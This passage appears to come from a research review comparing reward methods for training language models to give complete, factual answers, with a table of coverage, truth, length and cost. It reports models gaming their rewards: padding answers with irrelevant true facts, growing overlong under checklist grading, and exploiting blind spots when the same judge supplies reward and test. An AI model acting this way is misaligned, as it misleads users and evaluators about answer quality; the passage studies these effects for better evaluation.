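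The "+ 1" in the precision term may be part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. An answer with two claims, both true, scores 2/3 instead of 1. With this term alone, the one-sentence reply about wind energy would score lower than the full reply, so the result is not a clean test of rewarding precision alone.

Before reinforcement learning, selecting for precision did make answers less detailed. The researchers had the model write ten responses to each prompt and trained it to imitate the most precise one, and supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. For a version trained with DPO, they used only pairs of responses of similar length, because more factual responses tend to be shorter and the model would otherwise learn to be brief.

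The more serious side effect of rewarding precision and detail was irrelevance. In an early experiment, someone asked the model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Each of those facts could raise F, which explains how this reward produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate.

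Chen and colleagues' main model was rewarded for precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail. It wrote 23% more supported claims than the original model, and GPT-4o slightly preferred its answers. But neither F nor B measures coverage directly. An answer with 29 supported claims about the advantages of wind energy could still omit every disadvantage, and only the judge's general preference would penalize the omission. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* instead rewards answers by checking them against a prepared list of facts, and adds a general quality score and a penalty for excessive length.

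### Coverage, truth, length and cost

| Method | Coverage | Truth | Length | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised examples, Liu and colleagues | No separate measure | Revision sometimes expanded false claims | Training responses grew from 44 to 143 words | 129 person-days of expert work |
| Longest examples, Zhao and colleagues | No separate measure | Knowledge scores about the same or slightly higher | Answers became much longer | Almost none |
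| Checklist with DPO, Viswanathan and colleagues | InFoBench rose from 78.1% to 84.1% | No direct test | Overviews replaced some answers in early runs | 92 hours of grading on eight GPUs |
| All-or-nothing checklist, He and colleagues | AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1% | No direct test | Answers became overlong without extra items | Human judgments on about 19,000 prompts |
| Precision and relevance, Chen and colleagues | Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 | Precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1% | Total claims fell from about 46 to 40 | At least 72 GPUs during training |

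Checklist rewards have the best evidence of improved coverage, because their tests count the requirements an answer meets, but they also have the clearest evidence of padding. The precision and relevance reward improved factual accuracy the most, cutting unsupported claims by half, but it doesn't ensure that an answer addresses each part of the request. Combining a checklist for coverage with a fact-check of the claims looks more promising than either alone, although these experiments don't compare the combination with both of its parts on the same model.

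Grading takes most of the time in the checklist method. Viswanathan and colleagues trained each model in only about three hours on the same eight GPUs. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the grading time to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, but gains on FollowBench became less consistent, with clear losses on content constraints. Omitted content is the error a developer would most want the grading to catch.

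### Did the same judge supply the reward and the result?

When the same model supplies the reward and grades the final test, training can exploit that model's blind spots and the test won't detect it. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for both. Their method also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, which have fixed answers, but those questions don't measure whether an explanation is complete.

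He and colleagues trained with their own judge and tested with o3-mini, but both judges used the same grading prompt and the same kind of checklist. On IFEval, where programs check the answers, the model's score rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%, though it had little room to improve. Viswanathan and colleagues tested on other researchers' benchmarks, and their model's average IFEval score rose from 77.3% to 78.6%.

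Chen and colleagues deliberately used different models to check claims and compare answers in training and testing. They used Llama models in training, and the original VERISCORE models and GPT-4o in testing. But the procedure for counting and checking claims stayed the same, and no people checked the results. The researchers cite an estimate of $4 per response for human checking, so checking 500 answers would cost about $2,000.

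Zhao and colleagues selected their examples by length, without a judge, and people confirmed the preference. Their comparison is therefore the most independent of these, but it only measures which answer people liked, not what the answer left out.

An independent test has to measure something that the training reward did not, so changing the judge is not enough. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from another model family ranked the models in the same order, and the disagreement appeared only when a judge had no checklist. People who know the subject should write the requirements before they read any answers, and should include what a good answer leaves out. Other graders should then compare the answers without the list, and fact-checkers should check the claims that training added.

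The prompts also need to include simple requests. A model that has learned to add useful explanations to hard questions may add them to everything, and a test with only hard questions would count that as an improvement. If someone asks for the sum of two numbers, the original model's one-line answer should win.
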